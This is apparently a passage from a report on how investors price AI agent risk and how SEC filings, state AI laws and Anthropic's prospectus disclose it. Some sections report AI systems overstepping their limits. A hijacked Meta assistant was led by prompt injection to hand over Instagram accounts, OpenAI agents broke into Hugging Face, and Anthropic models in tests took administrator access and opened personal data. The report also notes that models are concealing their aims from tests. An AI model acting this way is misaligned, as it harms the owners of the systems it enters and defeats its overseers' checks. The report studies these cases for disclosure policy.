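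Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun (2023), in *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk*, looked at options instead. They counted cyber terms in 348,393 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results and analysts question them, and kept only the terms that had helped to predict real attacks. When a company went from no such terms to at least one, options that insure against a crash in its shares over the next three months became relatively more expensive. The increase was only 1.6% of a standard deviation, so traders responded very slightly to cyber risk. Returns in the same quarter were also a little lower, which is consistent with investors marking the shares down when they learned of the exposure.

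Much of the effect on crash insurance came from worry about cyber risk in general. When Jamilov and colleagues accounted for how much all companies were discussing cyber risk, the effect of a company's own exposure fell by 60%. Crash insurance also became more expensive for companies that had not mentioned cyber risk if others in the same country and industry had. Worry could spread at least as easily among agent companies that rent the same model.

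Nobody can yet repeat the Florackis method for AI agents, because it requires a list of companies that have had serious incidents, along with their earlier filings. Florackis and colleagues used 69 major cyberattacks. OpenAI, where the worst agent incidents happened, has published no annual report of this kind.

### Companies that use AI

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, applied both methods to AI. They start with a model of a company that might suffer a rare loss, such as a data breach or a lawsuit over a discriminatory algorithm. The yearly chance of the loss, p, and its average size, L, are

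p = p₀ + η · z · (1 − s)²

L = L₀ + ν · (1 − s)

Here z is how much the company uses AI, and s is how well it manages social risks such as data privacy and product safety. Both run from 0 to 1. The constants η and ν set how much harm poor management does, and p₀ and L₀ are the chance and size of loss that good management cannot remove. Because (1 − s) is squared, the worst-managed companies gain most from improving. If p₀ is zero, η is 8% and z is 1, raising s from 0 to 0.25 cuts the yearly chance of a loss from 8% to 4.5%, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 cuts the chance only from 0.5% to zero.

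The company's value is then

V = (π − p · L) / (r + λ), where λ = μ · p · L²

π is profit in a year without an accident, r is the return investors would require without the rare loss, and λ is the premium they add because of it. The constant μ reflects how much they dislike rare losses. With the figures used earlier (π of $100 million, p of 2%, L of $500 million, r of 10% and λ of 1%), V is $818 million. Doubling the chance to 4% cuts V to $667 million. Doubling the loss to $1 billion instead cuts it to $571 million, although the expected loss is $20 million a year in both cases. The difference arises because λ depends on the square of the loss.

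The model assumes that λ exists, but diversified investors may not demand extra return for the risk of a rare loss specific to one company, so the assumption needs to be tested with data.

Ceccarelli and Wang studied stock returns after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which they treat as the moment investors became aware of both the benefits and the risks of generative AI. To measure s, they used ESG scores, which rate how companies handle environmental, social and governance matters. In the two weeks after the release, the fifth of companies with the lowest scores had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, while the fifth with the highest had +1.0%, a gap of about 4 percentage points.

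The gap was widest where the model predicts. Mainly the companies in the bottom fifth lost out, and the rest differed little from one another. The penalty was 4.8 percentage points larger for badly rated companies that were also heavily exposed to AI, as measured by their staff, the tasks they perform and the data they hold. Social scores, especially for data privacy, explained the returns better than environmental or governance scores.

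The timing is less convincing. The relationship between ESG scores and returns was not statistically significant over the first three days, only over longer periods, when returns are more likely to reflect other news. On the day of ChatGPT's release, the chair of the Federal Reserve signalled that interest rate rises would slow, and US shares jumped about 3%. The period ended on the day the Fed raised rates by half a point. Ceccarelli and Wang controlled for each company's debt and sensitivity to the market, which removes some of this influence but perhaps not all. The result also depended on the rating used. Scores from S&P Global supported it, but those from Sustainalytics, another rating company, did so only after a correction for noise in the ratings.

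A second event is more closely connected to safety. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and press reports linked the decision to disputes over safety. Companies with low ESG scores again did worse, especially those heavily exposed to AI. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with an abnormal return about 0.5 percentage points higher over four trading days. The news contained little information about what AI could do, so changed expectations about productivity are a less likely explanation than they were after ChatGPT's release.

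Ceccarelli and Wang then asked whether investors had lowered their profit forecasts or begun to demand a premium for the risk. Analysts' earnings forecasts changed no more for badly rated companies than for others, but crash insurance on the badly rated companies became relatively more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors demanded a premium. However, analysts forecasting next year's earnings may leave out a remote disaster, and crash insurance also becomes more expensive when traders think a crash is more likely. The relative price increase was significant only at the 10% level and was not clearly larger for companies more exposed to AI, although it should have been if AI was the cause. Ceccarelli and Wang suggest that the options data were too noisy to show the difference.

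The returns in 2023 and 2024 are the most striking result and the hardest to accept as a risk premium. Among companies heavily exposed to AI, buying the worst-rated fifth and betting against the best-rated fifth gained about 55% in two years. The same strategy gained about 16% among less exposed companies. After adjustment for standard factors, the strategy earned just over 0.08% a day, or about 20% a year, among the heavily exposed companies.

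A premium of that size does not fit the earlier fall in price. If investors had raised the return they required from 10% to 30%, the shares would have lost two-thirds of their value. A fall of 4.8% implies a rise from 10% to only about 10.5%. The later returns are about 40 times the premium that the fall implies, so most of them must have another source.

This result could be luck. Only 211 companies counted as heavily exposed, so each fifth held about 42, and Ceccarelli and Wang do not claim to have established a new priced risk. The AI boom could also explain it. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied shares that tend to rise when people use more AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the fifth of shares with the strongest link to AI use returned 0.6% a week more than the fifth with the weakest. Borri and colleagues caution that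 investors may have been learning which companies AI would help. While that is happening, almost any characteristic shared by the winners can look like a risk that earns investors a higher return.

Even a conclusive result would apply only indirectly to agent companies. Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies because they wanted to study companies that use AI rather than develop it. Their sample can include a retailer with a customer service agent but not the company that built the agent. The retailer can replace a faulty agent with a competitor's, but the developer may lose its main product.

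ESG scores are also an indirect measure of safety. Companies with higher scores had fewer cyber incidents in 2023 and 2024, so the scores contain some information about risk. But they may also reflect how well a company is managed in general. A good rating for data privacy does not show whether a developer can stop its agents from using permissions they were not meant to have.

### News about AI risk

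In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) measured how each company's shares moved with news about different kinds of AI risk, rather than rating the companies. Shen then checked whether the shares that moved most with news about a given kind of risk earned higher returns. This sample does include technology companies.

The news came from 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 2016 and 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. A statistical method sorted them into 18 topics by finding words that tend to appear together, and Shen kept the 14 topics that dealt with harm from AI. Software then compared each topic's main words with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that groups AI risks into seven categories. Four categories matched at least one topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental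 harm. For each, Shen built a daily measure of news volume and subtracted the part predictable from the previous day's news, which left the surprise in that day's coverage.

Of the four risks, only misinformation earned a premium. After adjustment for standard factors, shares that tended to rise with surprises in this category returned between 0.49% and 0.57% a month more than shares that tended to fall. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.43% and not statistically significant. Shen ran 75 versions of the adjusted comparison, and 24 gave a significant result, all positive. A separate test on individual shares, which included all four risks together, gave a positive and significant result in all 30 versions. Those versions use largely the same data, so they are not 30 separate confirmations.

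The sorting was imprecise. When Shen remeasured the shares' sensitivity to misinformation news in the month after sorting them, the difference between the most and least sensitive groups had shrunk by about 95%. The groups stayed in the same order, but most of the apparent difference between them had been noise.

Shen's "misinformation" label is also misleading. The category drew on a single topic covering elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. The measure peaked when governments acted, for example when the European Union passed its AI Act and when the White House issued an executive order on AI.

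The direction of the result fits policy news better than misinformation. Shares that do well in bad times are valuable as protection, so investors accept lower returns on them. If more "misinformation" news meant worse times, shares that rose with it should have earned less, but they earned more. Shen therefore suggests that the news signalled clearer rules, and that investors want compensation for holding shares that suffer when the rules are uncertain. This explanation is reasonable, but Shen arrived at it partly by examining what the measure picked up. A developer could have high exposure to this policy risk because a new law would change its sales, even if its agents never harmed anyone.

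The category closest to agent failure is "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". Shen expected it to earn no premium, because most technical failures still affect particular systems and users. Shen couldn't test this prediction because the method gives weak matches a weight of zero, and none of the 14 topics resembled the category closely enough. Articles about failures may have been too few, or too scattered among other topics, to produce a match. The sample also ends in December 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

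### What remains unknown about agent companies

Ceccarelli and Wang studied companies that use AI, and Shen included developers but had no measure of system failure. Their studies do not show whether investors demand a premium for the risk that a developer's own agents will cause serious harm, whether investors subtract the expected loss from a company's value, or whether a careful developer's shares are worth more than a careless one's, all else being equal.

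More data on returns will not settle these questions soon, because there are too few listed agent companies. Suppose there were 20, and a researcher compared the 10 riskiest with the 10 safest. If each company's annual returns were independent and had a standard deviation of 40%, the difference between the two groups' average returns would have a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points a year. Detecting a premium of one percentage point would take nearly 1,300 years of data, and detecting one as large as the 8.3% reported for cyber risk would still take almost 19.

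Options on a listed developer's shares could help sooner, but mainly by showing sudden changes in the perceived risk. Suppose a serious accident would cut a $100 share to $50. A three-month put with a strike price of $70 would then pay $20. If the chance of the accident is 2% a year, or about 0.5% over three months, this risk adds only 10 cents to the put's value, which is hard to separate from the effect of everything else that might make an AI company's shares crash. If an accident at a rival made traders think the chance was 10% a year, the risk would add about 50 cents. Researchers could look for that increase within days by comparing the developer's options with those of technology companies that do not sell agents.

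## Reading what companies must disclose

Traders can price only the risks they know about. They learn about a listed company's risks mainly from the documents it files with the SEC, where misleading statements can lead to fines and lawsuits. The SEC has declined to write special disclosure rules for AI, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, so investors have to work out which agent failures the general rules cover.

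### What counts as material

Most of the rules depend on materiality. Under the US Supreme Court's 1976 test, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In 1988 the Court applied the test to events that may never happen, such as a merger still under negotiation. A company has to weigh both the probability of such an event and its magnitude.

The company in the earlier example earns $100 million a year and has a 2% yearly chance of losing $500 million. The expected loss is 10% of its yearly profit, and the accident would cost five years of profit, so a reasonable investor would want to know about the risk. At a company that earns $60 billion a year, the same accident would cost less than 1% of one year's profit and probably would not be material. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb of 5% of profit, although SEC staff warned in 1999 that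 no percentage is enough to decide whether something is material.

The same faulty agent can therefore be material at a start-up and immaterial at Alphabet. Harm to victims counts only if it is likely to cost the company money or otherwise change what investors think of it. The company also judges materiality itself, using facts that investors can't see.

### The annual report

A listed US company must explain in its annual report, Form 10-K, what makes its shares risky and how each risk affects it in particular. Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, governs this risk factors section. The company must also report material changes to these risks in its quarterly reports, Form 10-Q. The smallest listed companies may leave the section out, and some specialist agent companies will be small enough to do so.

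Item 106, which the SEC added in 2023, covers cybersecurity. According to the online guide *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update*, a company must describe how it identifies and manages material cyber risks, how its board oversees them and what role its managers play. It must also state whether such risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. The rule concerns the company's own systems and data, so a developer can comply fully without explaining how it tests whether its agents stay within their permissions.

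### Form 8-K and the four-day deadline

Companies must report material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for major events, and describe each incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Shares fell by about 3% on average after these filings.

The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. If it discovers an intrusion on Monday 2 March 2026 and decides on Tuesday 24 March that the damage is material, the filing is due on Monday 30 March, four weeks after the discovery. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but the rule sets no fixed deadline for the decision. The US Attorney General can also postpone a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

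The definition of an incident matters more for agents than the deadline does. It covers unauthorised events, including accidental ones, that endanger the company's own information systems or the data in them. Those systems include ones that the company uses but another firm runs. A company can voluntarily report other news under Item 8.01 of the same form.

### One agent failure in the filings

In April 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta had authorized the assistant to help users recover their accounts, and the hackers got it to link accounts to email addresses they controlled by entering simple text prompts. The hijacked accounts included those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force, as well as the former Obama White House account. The hackers posted pro-Iranian messages on some accounts and offered others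 for sale.

Allmendinger and colleagues compared what Meta told investors before and after the Instagram attack. In its annual report of January 2026, Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" and wrote that its AI projects "may introduce" new vulnerabilities. (Prompt injection means feeding an AI system text that tricks it into following an attacker's instructions.) In its next quarterly report, filed on 30 April, 13 days after the attacks began, Meta changed "may introduce" to "have introduced" and added that users of AI agents were exposed to these risks. It did not report the Instagram attack, perhaps because it did not yet know about it, and investors could not have told from the new wording that anything had happened.

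The attack seems to fit the definition in Item 1.05, since outsiders gained unauthorised access to accounts on Meta's systems. But Meta earned more than $60 billion in 2024, so the attack would have had to cost about $3 billion to be material by the 5% rule of thumb. The four-day deadline for disclosure starts only if Meta determines that the attack was material. Under Item 106, Meta's next annual report must mention the attack only if the attack has materially affected the company or is reasonably likely to.

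The same attack, however, could drive away most customers of a company whose only product was an account-recovery agent. That company would have to file an 8-K within four business days of concluding that the attack was material.

Other agent failures may fall outside Item 1.05 however much they cost. If an agent deletes a database on a customer's computers, the customer may have to file because it owns the damaged system, but the agent's developer probably would not. CrowdStrike reported its July 2024 outage, which struck customers' machines rather than its own, under Item 8.01. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents endangered another company's systems, so Item 1.05 would probably not have required a filing about the damage there even if OpenAI had been publicly listed.

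### SolarWinds and vague security claims

A company that does describe its security can use vague or specific wording. The SEC's case against SolarWinds is the best-known test of the legal risk each carries. It concerned an attack the company disclosed in December 2020. The intruders had hidden malicious code in its software updates.

On 30 October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. It alleged that a security statement on the company's website claimed strong passwords and tight control over access to its systems, while employees were telling each other the opposite. It also called the company's risk factors generic, its first 8-K about the cyberattack incomplete, and its blog posts and press releases misleading. Finally, it claimed that the company's poor cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls.

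In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He ruled that the risk factors were an adequate warning to investors, that the 8-K was fair given what the company knew at the time, and that the accounting rules did not cover cybersecurity controls. He treated the blog posts and press releases as "puffery", meaning praise too vague for an investor to rely on. He let the fraud claim over the website's security statement proceed because the statement contained specific claims that the SEC could try to prove false. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, and the SEC dropped the case on 20 November 2025. SolarWinds paid no penalty, and no court decided whether the security statement was fraudulent.

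A developer that writes "safety is at the heart of everything we do" therefore takes little legal risk, and an investor learns almost nothing from the sentence. "Our agents cannot send a payment without human approval" is more useful because the developer could face a fraud claim if it is false. The SolarWinds ruling came from a trial court and does not bind other courts. The SEC may be less eager to bring such cases after dropping this one, but shareholders can still sue.

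Companies have also faced legal action for describing a past event as a mere possibility. Allmendinger and colleagues list settlements over this by Facebook ($100 million in 2019), Yahoo's successor Altaba ($35 million in 2018) and the publisher Pearson. Courts disagree about how far this liability extends, and in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a case against Facebook that could have resolved the disagreement. In another 2024 case, the Court ruled that shareholders cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, where the company says nothing on the subject.

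These rulings give a company's lawyers reason to prefer general warnings. A broad warning protects the company if something goes wrong, while a specific claim can turn out to be false. Shareholders also find it hard to challenge a company for saying nothing.

### What companies write about AI

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not when describing their business, which suggests that many were adding a standard warning.

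They then closely read what 50 companies wrote about AI. The companies wrote an average of 11 sentences about legal risks from AI, eight about competition and five about harm to society, a category that included technical failures and privacy breaches. None of the 50 mentioned dangerous capabilities or the risks of several AI systems interacting, both of which matter for agents. Large technology companies tended to blame other people's misuse of AI and seldom discussed faults in their own systems.

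Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe much of the wording as vague, hypothetical and boilerplate. They judged this from a small sample and had no systematic way to measure it. Allmendinger and colleagues partly measured it by having two AI models classify the warnings that matched 94 incidents. One model classified 46 warnings as describing the harm for the same kind of system, 43 as describing it only in general terms and five as not describing it at all. Many of the specific warnings came from Tesla, which has long told investors about crashes involving its driver-assistance software. At Alphabet, only five of 27 incidents had a specific warning.

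### How often the warnings match the harm

Allmendinger and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether companies had disclosed a type of risk before it caused harm. They compared 9,001 AI incidents from January 2016 to September 2026 with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. AI models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository. A human coder checked samples of the results and mostly agreed with them.

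For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. In 950 of these, about half, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in its next report. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times. It added the risk only afterwards in 99 cases and dropped an earlier warning in seven.

The gap between kinds of harm was much wider. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, in which software breaks, makes errors or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of "social system harms", which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Alphabet had already warned of harmful content when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet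 disclosed no matching risk before or after.

The figure for system failures is encouraging for investors in agent companies, because many agent accidents would belong to that group. The share of system failures in which companies did not disclose the relevant risk also fell, from 61% in 2016 to 2019 to 19% in 2024 to 2026.

However, a matching warning does not show that the company foresaw its own problem. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk beforehand in 62% of system failures. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year, and the warnings still matched 54% of system failures. Most of the matches therefore come from companies that warn about many things at once. (For social system harms, shuffling would have produced matches in 29% of cases, against the 1% observed, so chance does not explain that gap.)

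The timing of new warnings also suggests that companies responded more to the general attention to AI after ChatGPT's release than to their own accidents. On 972 occasions, a company disclosed a type of AI risk that it had not disclosed before. Only 6% of these disclosures came within a year of an incident of the same type at that company, while 27% came in the first quarter of 2024, when many companies were filing their reports for 2023.

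Investors learned even less after an incident. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Where they had already disclosed the risk, they left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unrelated or general edits in another 44%. An analyst will find far more of a developer's accident record in public incident databases than in its filings.

Company size explains part of the missing disclosure. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. Both companies are so large that a single accident is rarely material, so the missing disclosures do not necessarily violate the law, and Allmendinger and colleagues do not treat them as violations.

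The study's most serious limitation for valuing agent companies is that it excludes private developers. The 1,901 therefore include nothing from OpenAI, or from Anthropic, which listed after the study's data ended. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents, and their habits may differ from a single-product specialist's. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, often because no source names the company whose AI was misused.

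The databases also depend on press coverage, so they miss accidents that nobody reported. This matters for agents, which often work inside companies that don't want to publicise a failure. The researchers observed disclosures but not costs, so they can't tell whether a company kept quiet about an expensive risk or correctly judged that the harm would cost it nothing, a distinction that matters a great deal for pricing.

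### Duties that also bind private developers

Newer AI laws apply to private developers as well as listed ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power and places heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. Investors can read the safety framework these larger developers must publish, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and the further information they must publish when they release a new model.

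A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies, so an investor could learn that incidents had occurred but not at which developer.

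The reporting threshold is also high. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls counts too, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an agent destroyed $50 million of a client's records, the loss would bankrupt many small companies, but the developer would probably not have to report it under SB 53.

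New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, from 2028, will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could check claims that investors now have to take on trust, but this will help investors only to the extent that they can read the results.

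The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must report to the EU's AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must report to national market surveillance authorities. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that reports on these systems go to the authorities and not to the public.

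| Incident report | Who must file | Deadline | Can investors read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies | Four business days after finding the incident material | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No, only a yearly summary without names |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | No, it goes to the state |
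| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developers of the most capable models | Without undue delay | No, it goes to the AI Office |

Private developers don't have to file the most public report. The confidential reports may still help a buyer, who can ask to see them before an acquisition. They also make it riskier for a company to tell investors that an accident "could" happen after telling a regulator that one had happened.

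### The SEC's plans to require less

None of the SEC rules described above had changed by the end of October 2026, but the SEC was considering cuts to several of them. In February its chairman, Paul Atkins, and the head of its corporation finance division, James Moloney, complained that risk factors had become too long and defensive. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that their possible remedies included a standard list of baseline risks. A standard list would make the risks particular to one developer easier to spot, if companies still had to disclose them.

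In May the SEC proposed a more drastic change that would let most listed companies leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026). Only "large accelerated filers" would still have to include them. These are companies with at least $2 billion of shares in public hands that have been reporting for at least 60 months.

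The 60-month condition applies to companies of any size. Under the proposal as written, Anthropic could leave risk factors out of its regular reports until late 2031, despite being worth more than $1 trillion, and SpaceX could leave them out until mid-2031. Both would still be subject to the anti-fraud rules. They might also keep the risk factors section voluntarily, since US law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings.

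The SEC's fact sheet *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026) estimates that the lighter rules would cover 81% of listed companies but only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares. The estimate uses data from companies that filed in 2024, before SpaceX and Anthropic listed. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Georgiev (2026) objects that Congress meant the concession to be temporary and for new companies, while the plan makes it the permanent default for most listed companies. For AI companies, even a temporary concession is worrying, because the first five years after a developer lists may be when investors know least about how its agents behave.

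Smaller changes would also delay or reduce disclosure. The SEC has proposed letting companies replace quarterly reports with a half-yearly Form 10-S, which would include material changes to risk factors, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. If Meta had used that form in 2026, investors would have waited until about August for the new wording they received in April. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that the SEC is also considering simpler descriptions under Item 106, to avoid "shaming" companies into changing their practices. Banking groups have asked the SEC to stop requiring companies to report cyber incidents on Form 8-K.

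### A proposal to require more

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want the SEC to do for AI disclosure what it did for cybersecurity disclosure. They collected 7,856 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 that mentioned AI. About two-thirds of those they could classify contained good news, such as a new partnership, and safety rarely came up. Companies reported most of the AI news under Item 8.01, the voluntary category. Strauss and colleagues think this suggests the companies were unsure what the rules required.

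One proposal would add an 8-K item for AI incidents. A company would have to file when an AI failure had a material effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or finances. The proposal's examples include a model that misprices loans, an error that requires the company to compensate many customers, and the sudden loss of another firm's model that a product depends on. Such a loss could put an agent company that rents its model out of business.

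The annual report would gain a section on how the company tests and monitors its AI, who is responsible for it and which outside suppliers it relies on. Strauss and colleagues also want official guidance on what counts as a material AI incident, and continued prosecution of false claims about AI.

The new item would fill the gap left by Item 1.05 because it would apply no matter whose computers the agent had damaged. An agent developer would have to report a deleted customer database if the accident threatened its own sales. But companies would still only have to report accidents that were material to them, so Meta could probably have stayed silent about the Instagram attack, as could a developer whose agents broke into a stranger's website if the website's owner paid for the cleanup.

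Strauss and colleagues would extend reporting requirements to private developers by reversing parts of the 2012 JOBS Act. The act raised the number of shareholders at which a company must start reporting from 500 to 2,000, or to 500 shareholders who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income. A fund with hundreds of investors can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such funds and require a company to report once it had raised, for example, $1 billion privately. OpenAI, which was seeking $20 billion in a single round in late 2026, would be far above that limit. They do not discuss the possibility that a developer might raise money abroad to avoid reporting.

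### Whether harm to outsiders should count

A broader reform would replace the financial test, or add to it, with impact materiality, which requires a company to disclose serious harm to other people even if the harm never costs the company anything. The EU's sustainability rules combine the two tests, an approach known as double materiality. Their detailed standards cover ten topics, including climate change and workers, but none is specifically about AI.

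Allmendinger and colleagues argue that their results support impact materiality for AI, which would require companies to disclose the harm they may cause others as well as the financial risks to themselves. When Google's search changes hurt Turkish news sites, the damage to public debate fell on millions of readers, none of whom had an obvious claim against Alphabet. If nobody can make a company pay for a harm, a test based only on financial risk gives it no reason to disclose that harm. Even when companies had disclosed the type of risk behind an AI safety failure, they mostly described the danger to themselves, and in 245 of 383 such incidents they named nobody else who might suffer.

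The usual reply is that securities law exists to protect investors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, told the SEC that materiality has traditionally meant information useful to investors considering their economic return. On this view, Congress should protect the victims of AI through safety or consumer law, and a filing that lists many social harms would only make it harder to find the risks that affect the share price. Atkins and Moloney add that some disclosure rules are "regulation by shaming" because they pressure companies to adopt practices that no law requires.

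The reply explains the SEC's purpose well, but investors' interests may be broader than it assumes. A pension fund that owns shares in a developer may also own shares in companies that the developer's agents damage. Some of the developer's gain then comes at the expense of the fund's other holdings. The financial test leaves out this loss because it is applied to one company at a time.

Harm to outsiders can also cost a company money later. Before 2024, companies failed to disclose the relevant risk in 85% of incidents involving what researchers call representational harm, such as software that demeans an ethnic group. Since then the figure has been 3%. An investor relying on filings in 2023 would have had little warning of a risk that companies soon considered worth disclosing.

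Regulators could get much of the same information into filings without changing the materiality test by making companies pay for the harm. Allmendinger and colleagues point to the EU AI Act, which allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI, or up to $1.4 billion for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. If the chance of the maximum fine were 5%, the expected cost would be $70 million, and shareholders would want to know about it for purely financial reasons. But the prohibited uses, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, would not normally include an agent deleting a stranger's files by mistake.

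## Reading an AI developer's prospectus

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the SEC. The main part is the prospectus, which contains risk factors like those in an annual report. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It is a good test of what investors can learn about safety from a prospectus, because few companies have written so much about the dangers of their own product.

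Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. SpaceX's prospectus had 38 pages of them out of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words. The equivalent section was 50,400 words for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

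### Why the list is so long

A company selling shares has a strong legal reason to list every danger it can think of because, as in an annual report, a warning reduces its legal risk and costs almost nothing to print. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement was false or left out a material fact that the company had to disclose, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The main anti-fraud rule does not allow suits over pure omissions. If the shares became worthless, buyers could claim up to the offer price. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, so its theoretical maximum liability is about $93.5 billion.

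Anthropic has more reason than most companies to mention catastrophe in its prospectus, because its leaders talk about it in public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the prospectus had omitted the subject and a disaster followed, investors' lawyers would quote him. Anthropic itself warns that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

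The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of how likely the dangers are. If a company's lawyers would include a warning about rogue agents whether the yearly chance of an accident was 0.1% or 10%, the warning doesn't help an investor choose between the two figures. Quantinuum used more than three times as many words as Meta, but this doesn't mean quantum computers are three times as dangerous as social media. Many of Anthropic's pages also cover matters unrelated to safety, such as local opposition to data centres and the company's dependence on a few large customers.

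### Warnings an investor can use

A warning is informative if a safer company could not truthfully have written it. By that standard, the most useful passage is about cybersecurity tests in which four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Mills reports that one model found a password and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

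An investor can ask what Anthropic changed after those tests and whether later models have done the same thing. Most of the other safety warnings offer less to work with:

| Warning | What Anthropic adds to it | What an investor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Models may enter outsiders' systems | Four models did so in tests | Ask about fixes and repeat cases |
| Safeguards may fail | People have already got round some of them | Ask how often, and how quickly the company responded |
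| Models may help people build weapons | The most capable models have shown relevant abilities | Compare test results between models |
| Misaligned behaviour may become harder to measure | Models have become better at concealing their aims | Put less trust in a passed test |
| An accident at a rival may cause a backlash | No specific case | Expect AI shares to fall together |
| A catastrophe may cost more than insurers can pay | No amount | Ask for the limits of the company's policies |
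| AI may threaten humanity | No probability | Very little |

The warning about measurement matters because a passed safety test is weaker evidence if models can hide their behaviour. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, a test catches 90% of those, and safe models always pass. A model that passes has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. If models learn to hide their behaviour and the test catches only half of the dangerous ones, that chance rises to 5.3%. The test report would look the same in both cases, even though the risk is nearly five times as high in the second.

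Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI", including a rival's, could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring in sweeping regulation. Owning shares in several developers would give little protection against that, so it could affect the risk premium investors demand.

A named control is also useful, because investors can check whether it exists. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic would admit the independent evaluators it had promised in September, but would slow its development only if the whole industry did. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

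The sentence that attracted most of the headlines is at the other extreme. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it in full. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. It did not say in that sentence whether it shared the concern or how likely it thought such an outcome was. Even investors who take the warning seriously may not pay less for the shares, since a disaster on that scale would destroy their other investments too.

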